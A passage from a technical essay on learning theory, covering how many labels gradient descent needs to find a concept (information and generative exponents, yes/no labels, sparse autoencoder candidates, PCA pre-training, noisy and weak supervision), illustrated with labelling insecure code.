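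Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, with d = 5,000 and batches of 15,000 examples. For the link He₃, two steps on one batch gave the neuron a clear overlap with w*. Training on a new batch at every step produced no clear overlap, although it used more data. For He₄, neither method made progress in any fixed number of steps. Because He₄ is symmetric, no transformation brings its exponent below 2, so the overlap has to grow from its tiny random starting value, which takes more steps as d increases.

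Lee and colleagues allowed training to run longer and proved that about d labels, up to logarithmic factors, are enough for any polynomial link, including He₄. For links with k* of 3 or more, their method needs about d^(k*−1). In their experiment, a network of 1,024 neurons learned He₃ from roughly d examples when it reused them, while online training had not found the direction after more than d². These results disproved a conjecture by Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, that reusing data could reduce the number of labels only to about d^(k/2).

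The benefit disappears if the steps are too small. Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2025), in *From Information to Generative Exponent*, show this most simply with a method that makes only one pass over the data. For each example, it first updates the weight on the neuron's output, with a step size γ₂, and then uses the new output weight in updating w. The label enters both updates, so the change in w contains a term in y², multiplied by γ₂. For He₃ the number of labels is about

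d² or d/γ₂², whichever is smaller.

At d = 1,000, any γ₂ below about 0.03 leaves the number of labels needed at a million. Raising γ₂ to 0.1 reduces it to 100,000, and a γ₂ close to 1 reduces it to about 1,000 (own calculation, ignoring constants and logarithms). In simulations with d = 50, the number also stayed flat at small step sizes and then fell steadily. Batch reuse behaves similarly, and gives its full benefit only when the first of its two steps is about 1/d in size.

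This may explain why, as Tsiolis and colleagues point out, the best guarantees for gradient flow (the limit of infinitely small steps) still depend on the information exponent, even though gradient flow uses the whole dataset at every moment. Going over the data several times, as Burns and colleagues did, also doesn't by itself guarantee the lower number of labels, because the two steps on an example are consecutive in the proofs, whereas in ordinary fine-tuning many other updates come between them.

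Changing the loss is another way to go beyond correlations. With squared error, the label appears in the gradient only multiplied by a function of the input. Joshi, Misiakiewicz and Srebro (2024) show in *On the Complexity of Learning Sparse Functions with Statistical and Gradient Queries* that the difficulty of a problem for gradient methods depends heavily on the loss.

### Yes/no labels

None of these techniques lowers the exponent when the labels are yes or no. Write the two answers as +1 and −1. A function T of the label can take only two values, T(1) and T(−1), and a straight line passes through any two points:

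T(y) = a + b·y, with a = (T(1) + T(−1))/2 and b = (T(1) − T(−1))/2.

For j ≥ 1 the average of He_j(z) is zero, so the constant a drops out:

average of T(y)·He_j(z) = b · average of y·He_j(z) = b·c_j.

A coefficient that was zero for the original yes/no labels stays zero after the labels are transformed. (If the transformation gives both labels the same value, the result carries no information.) The generative exponent of a yes/no label therefore equals its information exponent. This holds even if some labels are randomly wrong, since a flipped label is still +1 or −1.

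The result agrees with the conditional definition of k*. If the average of He_k(z) is positive among the inputs labelled "yes", it must be negative among those labelled "no", because the overall average is zero. The label then correlates with He_k(z). If the label does not correlate with He_k(z), both averages must be zero. *The Generative Leap* (Damian, Lee and Bruna, 2025) makes the same argument in a footnote. Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues give an example of a yes/no label for which both exponents are 4, so finding the direction takes about d² labels.

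It is easy to see where batch reuse fails. The second step contributes powers of y, but when y is +1 or −1, y² is always 1 and y³ is just y. A new loss function fails in the same way, since for a given prediction it too can take only two values. More generally, one can split any function of an input and a yes/no label into two parts:

ψ(x, y) = [ψ(x, 1) + ψ(x, −1)]/2 + y·[ψ(x, 1) − ψ(x, −1)]/2.

A statistical query can be split into a part that doesn't involve the label and a part that is a correlation with it. *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability* (2010) credits this observation to Bshouty and Feldman, and *Non-Evolvability of Monotone DNF under the Uniform Distribution* (2026) gives the full reduction. The reduction assumes that the learner knows the input distribution. A developer with plenty of unlabelled code can estimate that distribution,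 so only the labels are hard to obtain.

For yes/no labels, any statistical query method needs at least about d^(k/2) labels when k is 2 or more. Smoothing the loss achieves this. Reusing examples may reduce the number of labels by a constant factor, but it can't change the power of d.

A supervisor who reduces a graded judgement to a yes/no verdict can make the problem harder. Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues show that processing the labels cannot lower the generative exponent, but it can raise it. Suppose a reviewer's private score for a snippet is z³ − 1.39z. This score has k = 1, so about d scores are enough to find the direction. If the reviewer reports only whether the score is positive, the label becomes the banded yes/no concept from the previous section, which has k = 3. At d = 1,000, the number of labels needed rises from about 1,000 to 32,000 with smoothing, or to a million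 with plain online training (own calculation).

This is a reason to ask reviewers for severity ratings, and to keep a weak model's probabilities instead of rounding them to yes or no, but only if the ratings contain information about the concept that the verdict lacks. For a simple threshold, where the verdict already has k = 1, a rating can reduce the number of labels needed by only a constant factor.

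### Concepts made of several directions

A security flaw often depends on several features of the code at once, and the number of labels needed then depends on whether the learner can pick up those features one at a time. Abbe and colleagues measure this with the leap. If each feature is +1 or −1, the label can be written as a sum of products of features. When the products are put in order, each one introduces some number of new features. The leap L is the largest of these numbers, for the order that makes the largest as small as possible. Online gradient descent then needs about d^(L−1) examples, or about d if L = 1.

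For instance, z₁z₂z₃z₄ has a leap of 4, because all four features appear together. The function

z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄

involves the same features but has a leap of 1. Its first term correlates with z₁ alone, so training finds z₁ quickly. Once the network has z₁, the product z₁z₂ is simply z₂ with a known change of sign, and is just as easy to find. Functions like this are called staircases. At d = 1,000 the staircase takes about 1,000 examples and the single product about a billion, ignoring constants.

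Training on such functions moves from one saddle to the next. Abbe and colleagues trained 300 neurons on inputs with 100 features, using a sum of four products that introduced one, four, four and five new features in turn. The test error stayed flat, then dropped sharply at the end of each plateau. Larger leaps had longer plateaus, with about d steps for the first product, d³ for each of the next two, and d⁴ for the last. The general rule is still a conjecture. They proved a version for certain two-layer networks with Gaussian inputs, and showed the saddle-to-saddle path only for leaps that grow during training.

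The faulty lock is an exclusive-or of two features, z₁z₂. Its leap is 2, so finding it takes about d labels, perhaps times a logarithmic factor. A bug that appears when an odd number of three conditions hold is a parity of three features, z₁z₂z₃. Its leap is 3, so finding it takes about d² labels. For Gaussian inputs, the corresponding label is the sign of a product of projections onto perpendicular directions. Damian, Lee and Bruna show that with r such directions both exponents equal r, and they give the first efficient algorithm that succeeds with about d^(r/2) labels when r is at least 2.

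The parity of three is so hard because the labels are restricted to yes/no answers. In *Fundamental computational limits of weak learnability in high-dimensional multi-index models*, Troiani, Dandi and colleagues (2024) study which directions an efficient iterative method can find when the number of labels is a fixed multiple of d. It can find all three directions if the label is the product z₁z₂z₃ of Gaussian projections, but none if the label is only the sign of that product. Squaring the product gives z₁²z₂²z₃², which tends to be large when z₁² is large, so it reveals the direction of z₁. Squaring the sign always gives 1, which carries no information about any direction.

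The table gives the number of labels at d = 1,000 from the formulas, ignoring constants (own calculation).

| Label | Information exponent | Generative exponent | Online gradient descent | Best efficient method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sign(z) | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| sign(z₁z₂) | 2 | 2 | 3,500 | 1,000 |
| sign(z₁z₂z₃) | 3 | 3 | 1 million | 32,000 |
| z₁z₂z₃ | 3 | 2 | 1 million | 1,000 |
| He₄(z) | 4 | 2 | 1 billion | 1,000 |

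The large numbers reflect limits on computation, because far fewer labels contain enough information to identify the concept. Suppose the concept is a parity of three among 1,000 yes/no features, and the reviewer is right 70% of the time. A program that checked all 166 million possible triples against the labels would need only about 400 labels to identify the right one (own calculation, assuming independent features that are each present half the time). Gradient descent doesn't search this way, and exhaustive search soon becomes impractical with more features or larger combinations.

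### Having some of the directions already

A pre-trained model may represent only some of the features that a concept depends on. Suppose the label is the parity of three signs, sign(z₁z₂z₃), and the model already represents z₁. Multiplying each label by the sign of z₁ leaves sign(z₂z₃), an exclusive-or of two signs. If the model also represents z₂, multiplying by both signs leaves sign(z₃), a simple threshold. At d = 1,000, online gradient descent needs about a million labels if the model represents none of the three features, 3,500 if it represents one, and 1,000 if it represents two (own calculation, ignoring constants), so the first feature accounts for most of the reduction.

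Damian, Lee and Bruna build their algorithm on this idea. After finding some directions, it treats the projections onto them as part of the label and searches for the rest. What matters is the leap that remains, which they define relative to the directions already known. Even a concept that looks hopeless can then become learnable in stages. In a poster on their work, Troiani and colleagues give the example

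z₁² + sign(z₁z₂z₃) + sign(z₃z₄z₅) + …

Only z₁ is within reach at the start. Finding it brings z₂ and z₃ within reach, which in turn brings in z₄ and z₅.

Fine-tuning also needs some signal that z₁ is relevant. In the staircase, the label's correlation with z₁ provides this signal, but a pure parity has no such correlation. If z₁ is one of 1,000 activations, nothing obvious would lead fine-tuning to combine it with the label. A developer who suspects that a handful of activations are relevant could try them one by one on the same labels, which takes computing time but few extra labels.

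Knowing only the subspace that contains the directions can also help. Ren and Lee (2025), in *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models*, study a sum of P identical functions, each applied to the input's projection onto a different one of P perpendicular directions. The function has a Hermite component of degree 2 and others of degree L and above, where L is at least 3. The degree-2 component reveals the subspace that the P directions span, but not the directions themselves. Online gradient descent finds this subspace first and then separates the directions inside it, so the power L−1 applies to the subspace's dimension, P, instead of to d. Training needs about d·P^(L−1) examples in total, compared with about P·d^(L−1) without the degree-2 component. For d = 1,000, P = 10 and L = 4, that is a million instead of 10 billion (own calculation, ignoring constants and logarithms).

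The constants in these formulas can be very large when there are many directions. Damian, Lee and Bruna describe a label that adds the squares of r − 1 projections to the sign of a product of r projections. The learner can find a subspace from the squares, but must then find the right axes within it before it can use the sign. They conjecture that the number of labels needed grows exponentially with r.

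### When the gap disappears

The high exponents depend on exact balance. A parity of three features has no correlation with any one of them if each is present in exactly half of the snippets. If each is present in 30% of them, the label has a correlation of about 0.15 with every one of the three, and the leap falls to 1 (own calculation). *Low-dimensional Functions are Efficiently Learnable under Randomly Biased Distributions* (2025) shows that most functions of a few yes/no features have a leap of 1 when the distribution is not uniform. Damian, Lee and Bruna similarly prove that, for Gaussian inputs, almost any linear distortion of the hidden directions lowers the generative exponent to 2 or less.

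This weakens the case for expecting huge gaps in practice, since features of real code are rarely balanced or independent. But a slight imbalance doesn't help much. If each condition holds in 45% of snippets, the correlation is only about 0.01, and detecting it takes about 200 times as many labels as when each holds in 30% (own calculation). The number of labels needed is then proportional to d in theory, but the constant is so large that a developer might see little difference from d².

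Many natural concepts also have low exponents to begin with. A flaw that requires two conditions at once, such as code that accepts outside input and passes it to a database unchecked, is roughly an intersection of two half-spaces. Damian, Lee and Bruna show that the exponent for any such intersection is at most 2, so about d labels are enough.

Learning a threshold along one direction takes only about d labels, even from scratch, so a gap that grows as a power of d arises only for concepts that a learner cannot read linearly in its starting coordinates. The condition is stricter for yes/no labels, which must be uncorrelated with every linear and quadratic function of those coordinates, because k = 2 adds at most a logarithmic factor.

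## What it means for a model to represent a concept already

So far, a represented concept has meant one that a classifier can read from the model's activations. That definition covers cases that need very different numbers of labels, such as 25 and 42,000 in the code-review example.

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter definition that is common in neuroscience. A pattern of activity counts as a representation if researchers can reliably decode the expected content from it and if changing the pattern changes the system's behaviour in the expected way. This excludes information that is present in the activations but has no effect. However, the definition is still a yes-or-no test, while the number of labels needed depends on how much information the labels still have to provide.

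The table lists five cases, from the most prior knowledge to the least. The label counts are for clean labels, meaning labels that are all correct, and the examples assume d = 1,000 (own calculation).

| Known before labelling | Order of clean labels needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The direction, but not which end means "yes" | 1 | 1 |
| A list of M directions that includes the right one | ln M | about 100 for M = 16,384 |
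| A subspace of s dimensions that contains the direction | s | about 70 for s = 10 |
| A starting overlap that doesn't shrink as d grows | d | 11,000 for k = 3 and an overlap of 0.3 |
| Nothing | d for k = 1, d^(k−1) for k ≥ 2 | 1 million for k = 3 |

The top row assumes that the direction classifies every example correctly. If the direction is right on 90% of them, a majority vote over three labels still identifies the correct end 97% of the time. The bottom row is for plain online gradient descent from a random start and omits the logarithmic factor at k = 2.

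For a known subspace, the table's figures are based on a yes/no threshold, which has k = 1. Averaging label times activation over s clean labels gives a classifier that is right about 71% of the time, and 7s labels raise this to 86% (own calculation, for equally variable Gaussian coordinates). If k is higher inside the subspace, the usual power law applies with s in place of d, so a concept with k = 3 and s = 10 needs about 100 labels instead of a million.

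A developer can sometimes move to a row of the table that requires fewer labels without changing the model or buying any labels. If the developer knows only that the concept lies somewhere among 1,000 activations, a tool that turns unlabelled activations into a list of candidate directions could reduce the number of labels needed from thousands to about a hundred.

### Picking one candidate from a list

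A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a language model's activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to a meaningful feature. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) examines such a dictionary, with 16,384 directions, for Google's Gemma 2 2B model.

Suppose that one direction in the dictionary matches the concept exactly, and that every other direction, used as a yes/no classifier, agrees with the labels half the time. The developer labels n random examples and picks the direction that agrees with the most labels. The right direction agrees with all n, so the developer can pick a wrong one only if it also agrees with all n by chance.

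Hoeffding's inequality limits that luck. The chance that the average of n independent yes/no outcomes exceeds its expected value by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²). For a wrong candidate to agree with three quarters of the labels, it must exceed its expected half by t = 1/4, which has a probability of at most

exp(−2n/16) = exp(−n/8).

There are fewer than M wrong candidates, so the chance that any of them does this well is at most M·exp(−n/8). To keep that below a chosen failure probability δ, the developer needs

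n ≥ 8·ln(M/δ).

For M = 16,384 and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is 12.7 and n is 102. Expanding the list to a million candidates would raise n to only 135 labels (own calculation).

About 100 labels is more than the idealised problem requires. If the right candidate never disagrees with a label, the developer can discard any candidate after its first mistake. A wrong candidate then survives n labels with probability 2^(−n), and 19 labels are enough. But features learned without labels rarely match a human concept exactly, so 100 is the more useful figure because it leaves room for some mistakes. A feature that matches the concept on 90% of examples has at most about a 1% chance of agreeing with fewer than three quarters of 102 labels (own calculation).

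Wrong candidates can agree with the labels more than half the time. If only 10% of the labelled snippets are insecure, a feature that never fires agrees with 90% of the labels. Ruling out a whole dictionary of such features takes about 121 labels, compared with 19 if they agreed half the time, even when the right candidate matches every label (own calculation). A roughly balanced sample avoids this problem. Near-duplicates of the right direction are harder to rule out, but choosing one by mistake does little harm.

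A more serious problem is that the list may not include the right direction. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random starts produce different dictionaries. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) compared such runs on ten language models and found that only 44% to 68% of features had a close match in another run. A concept could therefore have its own direction in one dictionary and none in another. More labels can't add a missing direction, but the first hundred would probably reveal that it's missing, because no candidate would agree with three quarters of them.

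### When a handful of labels is enough

A yes/no label carries at most one bit of information, so singling out one of 16,384 (2¹⁴) equally likely candidates takes at least 14 labels. Finding a direction in an s-dimensional subspace instead means estimating s − 1 continuous unknowns, and the labels have to provide evidence about all of them. A classifier trained on five clean labels with 1,000 equally variable activations is right 52% of the time (own calculation).

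A handful of labels can therefore surface a concept only if its direction is already known or is on a list of candidates. A known subspace is also enough if its dimension s is two or three, but that is close to knowing the direction. A large starting overlap may produce a usable classifier with no labels, but improving that classifier by gradient descent still takes a number of labels proportional to d.

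Five yes/no labels can distinguish at most 32 equally likely candidates. In the cases where Burns and colleagues found that five-example prompts worked nearly as well as full fine-tuning, the large models must in effect have been choosing among very few candidates, or the wording of the prompt must have indicated the task.

A few labels can also be enough for a long list of candidates if the model strongly favours some over others. If the learner ranks the candidates and picks the highest-ranked one that fits every label, only candidates ranked above the right one can be mistaken for it. When the right one is in 20th place, nine clean labels are enough for a 5% failure rate, however many candidates come after it (own calculation). Burns and colleagues left open how to define a salient concept precisely. This ranking suggests one way, which is to treat a concept as more salient the higher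 it ranks before any training on labels.

### What unlabelled data can reveal

Pre-training has no labels for the concept, so the model can learn the direction only from the inputs, and sometimes the inputs contain no information about it. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) point out in *On the Provable Advantage of Unsupervised Pretraining* that if inputs are Gaussian and vary equally in every direction, no amount of unlabelled data can help identify the directions that a later task will depend on.

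The simplest inputs that do contain a clue have a spiked covariance, meaning that they vary more along one direction than along all the others. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), a textbook, writes such an input as the sum of noise and a signal confined to a line:

x = g + √λ·g₀·v

Here g is a standard Gaussian vector in d dimensions, g₀ is a standard Gaussian number, v is the direction of the spike and λ is its strength. The variance is 1 + λ along v and 1 in every perpendicular direction. With λ = 1 and d = 1,000, the variance along v is twice that in any perpendicular direction but only 0.2% of the total.

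Principal component analysis (PCA) estimates this direction from the unlabelled examples. It computes their covariance matrix, which records how each pair of coordinates varies together, and takes the matrix's leading eigenvector, the direction of greatest variance in the sample. With unlimited data, this eigenvector is v.

With N examples, chance makes some directions look more variable than they are. When N = d, pure noise with variance 1 everywhere produces a direction with a sample variance of about 4. A weak spike disappears among these. PCA finds v only if

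λ > √(d/N).

Below this threshold, as *Sparse PCA* (2024) explains, the leading component becomes perpendicular to the spike as d grows, so it contains no information about v. Above it, the squared overlap between the leading component and v approaches

(1 − d/(Nλ²)) / (1 + d/(Nλ)),

a standard formula that appears in *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026). For d = 1,000 and λ = 1, PCA learns nothing from 1,000 examples, reaches an overlap of 0.77 with 4,000, and reaches 0.90 with 10,000. For λ = 0.1 it needs more than 100,000 examples to find anything (own calculation). Such numbers are small by the standards of pre-training, which is why theorists often treat v as known.

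With several spikes, unlabelled data reveal a subspace, and labels are needed only to locate the concept within it. Ge and colleagues prove this for inputs driven by r hidden factors, when the label is a noisy linear function of those factors. If the factors are strong enough, N unlabelled and n labelled examples give a prediction error of about d/N + r/n, where d is the number of input coordinates. Labelled examples alone usually give about d/n. With 1,000 coordinates, ten factors and plentiful unlabelled data, the same accuracy takes about a hundredth as many labels.

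They also consider inputs that fall into K clusters, where the answer is mostly "yes" in some clusters and mostly "no" in the others. Pre-training finds the clusters, so labels are needed only to show which answer goes with each one. The top row of the table is the case with two clusters. However, the proof requires the cluster centres to be very far apart. For two clusters at d = 1,000, the centres must be more than 80 times as far apart as a point typically is from its own centre (own calculation), and secure and insecure code are surely not separated that widely.

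PCA is a crude model of pre-training, because a language model learns to predict the next token, not to find directions of high variance. Networks that learn to reconstruct their inputs are closer to PCA. In experiments in *Optimal Representation Size* (Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues, 2026), such networks recovered the same subspace as PCA when they had enough data, and tended to memorise the examples when they didn't. PCA still captures the general idea that unlabelled inputs can help identify useful directions, and it is simple enough to prove theorems about.

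### Why gradient descent can miss a helpful spike

Mousavi-Hosseini, Wu and colleagues (2023) proved in *Gradient-Based Feature Learning under Structured Data* that training from a random start can become impossible when the spike points along w*, even though the inputs then contain information about that direction. They studied a single neuron with the common ReLU activation function, with w rescaled to length one throughout. They assumed unlimited data and infinitely small steps, so noise could not cause the failure. For any link with k of 3 or more and a perfectly aligned spike of moderate strength, the overlap stayed at about 1/√d forever, with at least 99% probability. "Moderate" here includes strengths up to about d^((k−2)/(k−1)), which is about 32 for k = 3 and d = 1,000.

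To see the reason, expand the squared error. If ŷ is the neuron's output, then

average loss = ½·average(ŷ²) − average(ŷ·y) + constant.

When inputs vary equally in all directions, the average of ŷ² is the same for every w, so only the correlation between ŷ and y matters. If the inputs have a spike along w*, w·x varies more as w turns towards w*, which increases the average of ŷ². This creates a push away from w* proportional to the overlap m, while the pull towards w* is proportional to m^(k−1). When k is 3 or more and m is tiny, the push is stronger than the pull.

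Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues removed the push by dividing w·x by its standard deviation across the inputs, so that the average size of the output no longer depends on w. Batch normalisation, a common technique in neural networks, does something similar. They then multiplied the gradient by the inverse of the covariance matrix, a step called preconditioning, which stops the spike from dominating the updates. With both changes, the number of labels needed for a fixed accuracy is about

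d·m₀^(−2(k−1)),

where m₀ is now the initial correlation between w·x and w*·x. This method uses all the examples at every step, and without a spike its guarantee is d^k, one power of d worse than online training.

A strong spike raises m₀ because even a random w has some component along it, and the spike accounts for much of the variation in w·x. With k = 3, d = 1,000 and an aligned spike, the number of labels the guarantee requires falls from a billion to about a million at spike strength 32 and about 4,000 at strength 500 (own calculation, ignoring constants and logarithms). A spike only partly aligned with w* must be stronger to help at all. If the cosine between them is 0.1, its strength must exceed about 10.

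In these results w starts at random, and the spike helps only by stretching the inputs. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues remark that w could instead start at an estimate of the spike made from unlabelled data. With preconditioning and an alignment that doesn't shrink as d grows, the number of labels needed then falls to about d for any k.

### Starting from the spike

*Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Pre-training and Transfer Learning via Single-Index Models* (Jones-McCormick, Jagannath and Sen, 2025) analyses this kind of start for online gradient descent. The learner is a single neuron that is given the link function and must learn w*. The inputs have a spike of strength λ in direction v, and the cosine between v and w* is α. Both λ and α stay fixed as d grows. Training minimises the squared error and, as in the standard version, rescales w after every step. The paper compares starting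 from a random direction with starting from the direction PCA finds in unlabelled inputs from the same distribution.

The average loss now depends on two numbers, the overlap of w with w* and its overlap with the part of v perpendicular to w*. If v is close enough to w*, the PCA start lies in a region of this two-dimensional landscape from which following the loss downhill leads straight to w*. Any number of labels that grows faster than d, however slightly, is then provably enough to bring the overlap with w* to 1. The number of unlabelled examples also has to grow faster than d. How close v must be depends on the link, but for every Hermite polynomial of degree 3 or more, some alignment below 1 is enough.

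From a random start, training with far fewer than d² labels leaves the overlap near zero. This holds for links with k of 3 or more whose square also satisfies a certain condition. The same Hermite polynomials satisfy it. This is only a lower bound, so d² labels may not be enough. At d = 1,000, the numbers of labels needed from the two starts differ by at least a factor of nearly 1,000, ignoring constants.

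When the spike points exactly along w*, training from a random start fails however many labels there are. The loss has a local minimum at zero overlap, and training that starts within a certain distance of that minimum ends up there. That distance doesn't shrink as d grows, whereas a random start gets closer to zero overlap. The theorem covers step sizes small enough that the random movements along w*, which add up to about γ√n over n labels, stay well below d^(−1/3), or 0.1 at d = 1,000. These movements are therefore too small to carry w out of the minimum.

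The trap comes from the same push that Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues identified, and for a particular link one can compute its size. Take z³ − 3z with a perfectly aligned spike of strength λ = 0.5. Near m = 0, the slope of the average loss is approximately

18m − 142m²

(own calculation). Gradient descent moves against the slope, so the term 18m drives the overlap back to zero. This term comes from the growth in the neuron's outputs and would vanish without the spike. The term 142m² is the pull towards w*. The two balance at an overlap of about 0.13, and any run that starts below that loses its overlap.

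Jones-McCormick and colleagues found the same in simulations. With this link and spike, d = 1,000 and 1.5 million labels, a run that began at an overlap of 0.25 found w*, but in a run that began at 0.1 the overlap fell to zero. In other runs, the spike had strength 1 and a cosine of only 0.45 with w*, an angle of 63 degrees. The PCA start succeeded, while the random start made little or no progress. When they lowered the cosine far enough, the PCA start failed too.

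This qualifies the fourth row of the table. Any fixed positive overlap is enough if there is no spike, but with a spike the overlap must be large enough to start outside the trap.

The failure at any sample size is largely due to the training method rather than the lack of pre-training. In *Learning a Single Index Model from Anisotropic Data*, Braun, Minh and Imaizumi (2025) trained a neuron without rescaling w, using a loss that rewards only the correlation between outputs and labels. This loss has no ŷ² term, so it doesn't push the neuron away from w*. They proved that a random start then succeeds for a wide range of covariances, including the aligned spike, if the initial overlap is positive. For a spike of fixed strength and k of 3 or more, their guarantee still requires about d^(k−1) labels, so the PCA start keeps a large advantage, reducing the number of labels by a power of d.

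Both starts also use the same spiked inputs, so a learner that began at random could have run PCA on them without any labels. The theorems therefore compare a learner that uses the unlabelled data with one that ignores it, and they assume that the concept lies near the direction of greatest variance.

### Concepts in low-variance directions

That last assumption often fails, because variance is not the same as meaning. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), by Lampinen and colleagues, describes a small network trained to output two features of its input. The easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four inputs was odd. The network became perfectly accurate on both, yet in the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%.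 The leading principal components clearly separated the examples by the easy feature but showed no clear trace of the hard one.

This is partly because the network learned the easy feature first, and features learned early take up more of the variance. The gap narrowed when the researchers trained the network on the hard feature first. A nonlinear feature can also have several representations that are not linear transformations of one another, which spreads its variance over more dimensions. The researchers found similar biases in transformers, the type of network behind language models.

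The hard feature is a parity of four, which takes about d³ labels to learn from the raw input by online gradient descent. The easy feature takes only about d, so an existing representation of the hard feature saves far more labels. At least in this experiment, PCA missed the hard feature, which would have been the more valuable one to find.

In language models, the leading component may not represent a concept. Delisle and Tan found that a single direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the models they studied. This variance came from massive activations, which are unusually large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions and can be mostly independent of the input. Leaving out the first token of each text reduced the leading component's share from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but the share stayed at 99.7% in Qwen 2.5 7B. There would be no reason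 to expect a classifier that started from this direction to overlap with security or any other concept.

Removing the massive activations doesn't guarantee that the next principal components are useful. In *Fresh in memory* (2025), a linear probe could read from a language model's activations which of two datasets the model had trained on more recently, but the datasets overlapped completely on the two leading components. *The Geometry of Concepts* looked at differences between the activations for pairs of words. In the model's first layer, the leading component of these differences mainly reflected the length of the words' last tokens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, reports that PCA did worse than most other methods in recent tests of detecting concepts and steering models with them, though it beat sparse autoencoders at some tasks that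 involve locating features.

Variance is still some guide to where a concept lies. Njaradi and colleagues took activations from the Pythia family of language models, kept only the leading principal components, and trained linear classifiers to recognise the sentiment of a text. With 2,000 labels, the longer a model had pre-trained, the fewer components the best classifier used. With only about 100 labels, keeping many components was again best, which they take as a sign that sentiment aligns only weakly with the leading directions. Choosing the number of components by testing worked at least as well as using all of them. In the table's terms, this looks more like a subspace than a single spike near the concept.

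Low variance along the right direction also makes ordinary training harder. Braun and colleagues show that, for their version of gradient descent, d is replaced by an effective dimension, which is the total variance of the inputs divided by the variance along w*. Suppose there are 1,000 activations and the j-th has variance 1/j. The total variance is about 7.5, so the effective dimension is 7.5 for a concept along the first activation and 750 for one along the hundredth (own calculation). Their theorem assumes that the variance along w* doesn't shrink as d grows. Where it does, they expect estimating the covariance and correcting for it to be more efficient.

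A developer can make that correction without labels by rescaling the activations so that all directions have equal variance. A concept in a low-variance direction is then no harder to find than any other. But rescaling also removes any information that variance might have provided about the concept's direction. With 1,000 activations of equal variance, the concept could lie in any direction, and a linear classifier needs about 7,000 clean labels to reach 86% accuracy.

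## What makes a label weak

Two reviewers who both label 70% of code snippets correctly can make different kinds of mistakes. One might make mistakes at random, in which case more labels from that reviewer will eventually surface the right concept. The other might approve anything that looks tidy and so make the same kind of mistake every time, and more of those labels may surface the wrong concept.

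### Random mistakes

Take the list of 16,384 candidate directions again, one of which matches the concept. If the reviewer flips each label with probability η, the right candidate agrees with a fraction 1 − η of the labels, while each wrong one still agrees with half. The gap between them shrinks from 1/2 to (1 − 2η)/2, so a pass mark halfway across it leaves a margin of t = (1 − 2η)/4 instead of 1/4. With this margin, the Hoeffding bound from the previous section becomes

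n ≥ 8·ln(M/δ) / (1 − 2η)²,

where M is the number of candidates and δ the failure probability.

The factor 1/(1 − 2η)² contains a square because flips multiply the gap by 1 − 2η, while the chance variation in an average over n labels shrinks only as 1/√n. A gap half as large therefore takes four times as many labels to detect.

This bound is cautious. If the developer picks the candidate that agrees with the most labels, the chance that a given wrong candidate agrees with at least as many labels as the right one is at most (1/2 + √(η(1 − η)))ⁿ. The table shows both label counts for M = 16,384 and δ = 0.05 (own calculation).

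| Flip rate η | Labels needed, Hoeffding | Labels needed, sharper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 102 | 19 |
| 0.1 | 159 | 57 |
| 0.3 | 635 | 298 |
| 0.4 | 2,540 | 1,250 |
| 0.45 | 10,160 | 5,060 |

In the last column, the first few flips increase the number of labels needed by more than the factor alone would, because the developer can no longer discard a candidate after one mistake. At high flip rates, both columns grow in proportion to 1/(1 − 2η)².

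The developer can pick the candidate that agrees with the most labels without knowing η. A procedure by Angluin and Laird also estimates an upper limit on η by testing all the candidates against the labels in successive rounds. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) shows that the total number of labels this procedure uses has the same form as the formula above, with an extra 1 − 2η inside the logarithm.

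No learning method can avoid the factor of 1/(1 − 2η)². *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves that learning from randomly flipped labels takes at least a constant times D/((1 − 2η)²ε) examples, where ε is the allowed error and D measures how rich the class of possible concepts is. For a dividing plane in s dimensions, D is about s. The bound holds even for a quantum computer that receives its examples in superposition.

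Random flips have the same effect on gradient descent. They multiply the pull towards w* by 1 − 2η but leave the sideways noise as large as before. This multiplies both the largest safe step size and the progress from a step of a given size by 1 − 2η, so training needs 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many labels. At η = 0.3, a concept that took 1,000 clean labels takes about 6,250. The multiplier is the same for every information exponent k. Random flips change the constants but not the powers of d, so the ratio between the number of labels needed to surface a concept and the number needed to learn it stays roughly the same.

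The exponents would change if the supervisor got worse as the problem size d grew. Suppose the supervisor's error rate η rises with d so that 1 − 2η is about 1/√d. At d = 1,000, the supervisor is right 51.6% of the time. The number of labels needed is then multiplied by about d, so a concept that took about d clean labels would take about d² weak ones (own calculation).

### Labels that look like guesses

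Wu and Sahai (2025) study a supervisor of this kind in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*. As the problem grows, the accuracy of their weak labels approaches that of coin flips, yet the student can still approach perfect accuracy. The errors in the labels come from a weak model that the student can copy exactly. Wu and Sahai deliberately exclude independent noise because they expect the task to be much easier for a student that cannot represent the noise.

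Both models are linear classifiers on Gaussian features. The teacher trains on n clean labels, then labels m new examples for the student. The student has many more features than examples and uses the smallest weights that fit every weak label perfectly. The true concept lies along one of a few "favoured" directions, in which the features vary more than in others. The student's features favour these directions more strongly than the teacher's do, which is how the setup represents better pre-training.

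The theorem describes two phases. Below a threshold number of weak labels, the student is also guessing. Above the threshold, its error goes to zero. The formula is easier to read in terms of the effective dimension from the previous section, which is the total variance of the features divided by their variance along the concept. Call it D for the student and D′ for the teacher, and let d be the student's number of features. The threshold is then about

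(D²/d) × (D′/n),

provided D²/d exceeds the number of favoured directions (own rearrangement). The first factor is the number of clean labels the student would need, and the second is the extra cost of using this teacher.

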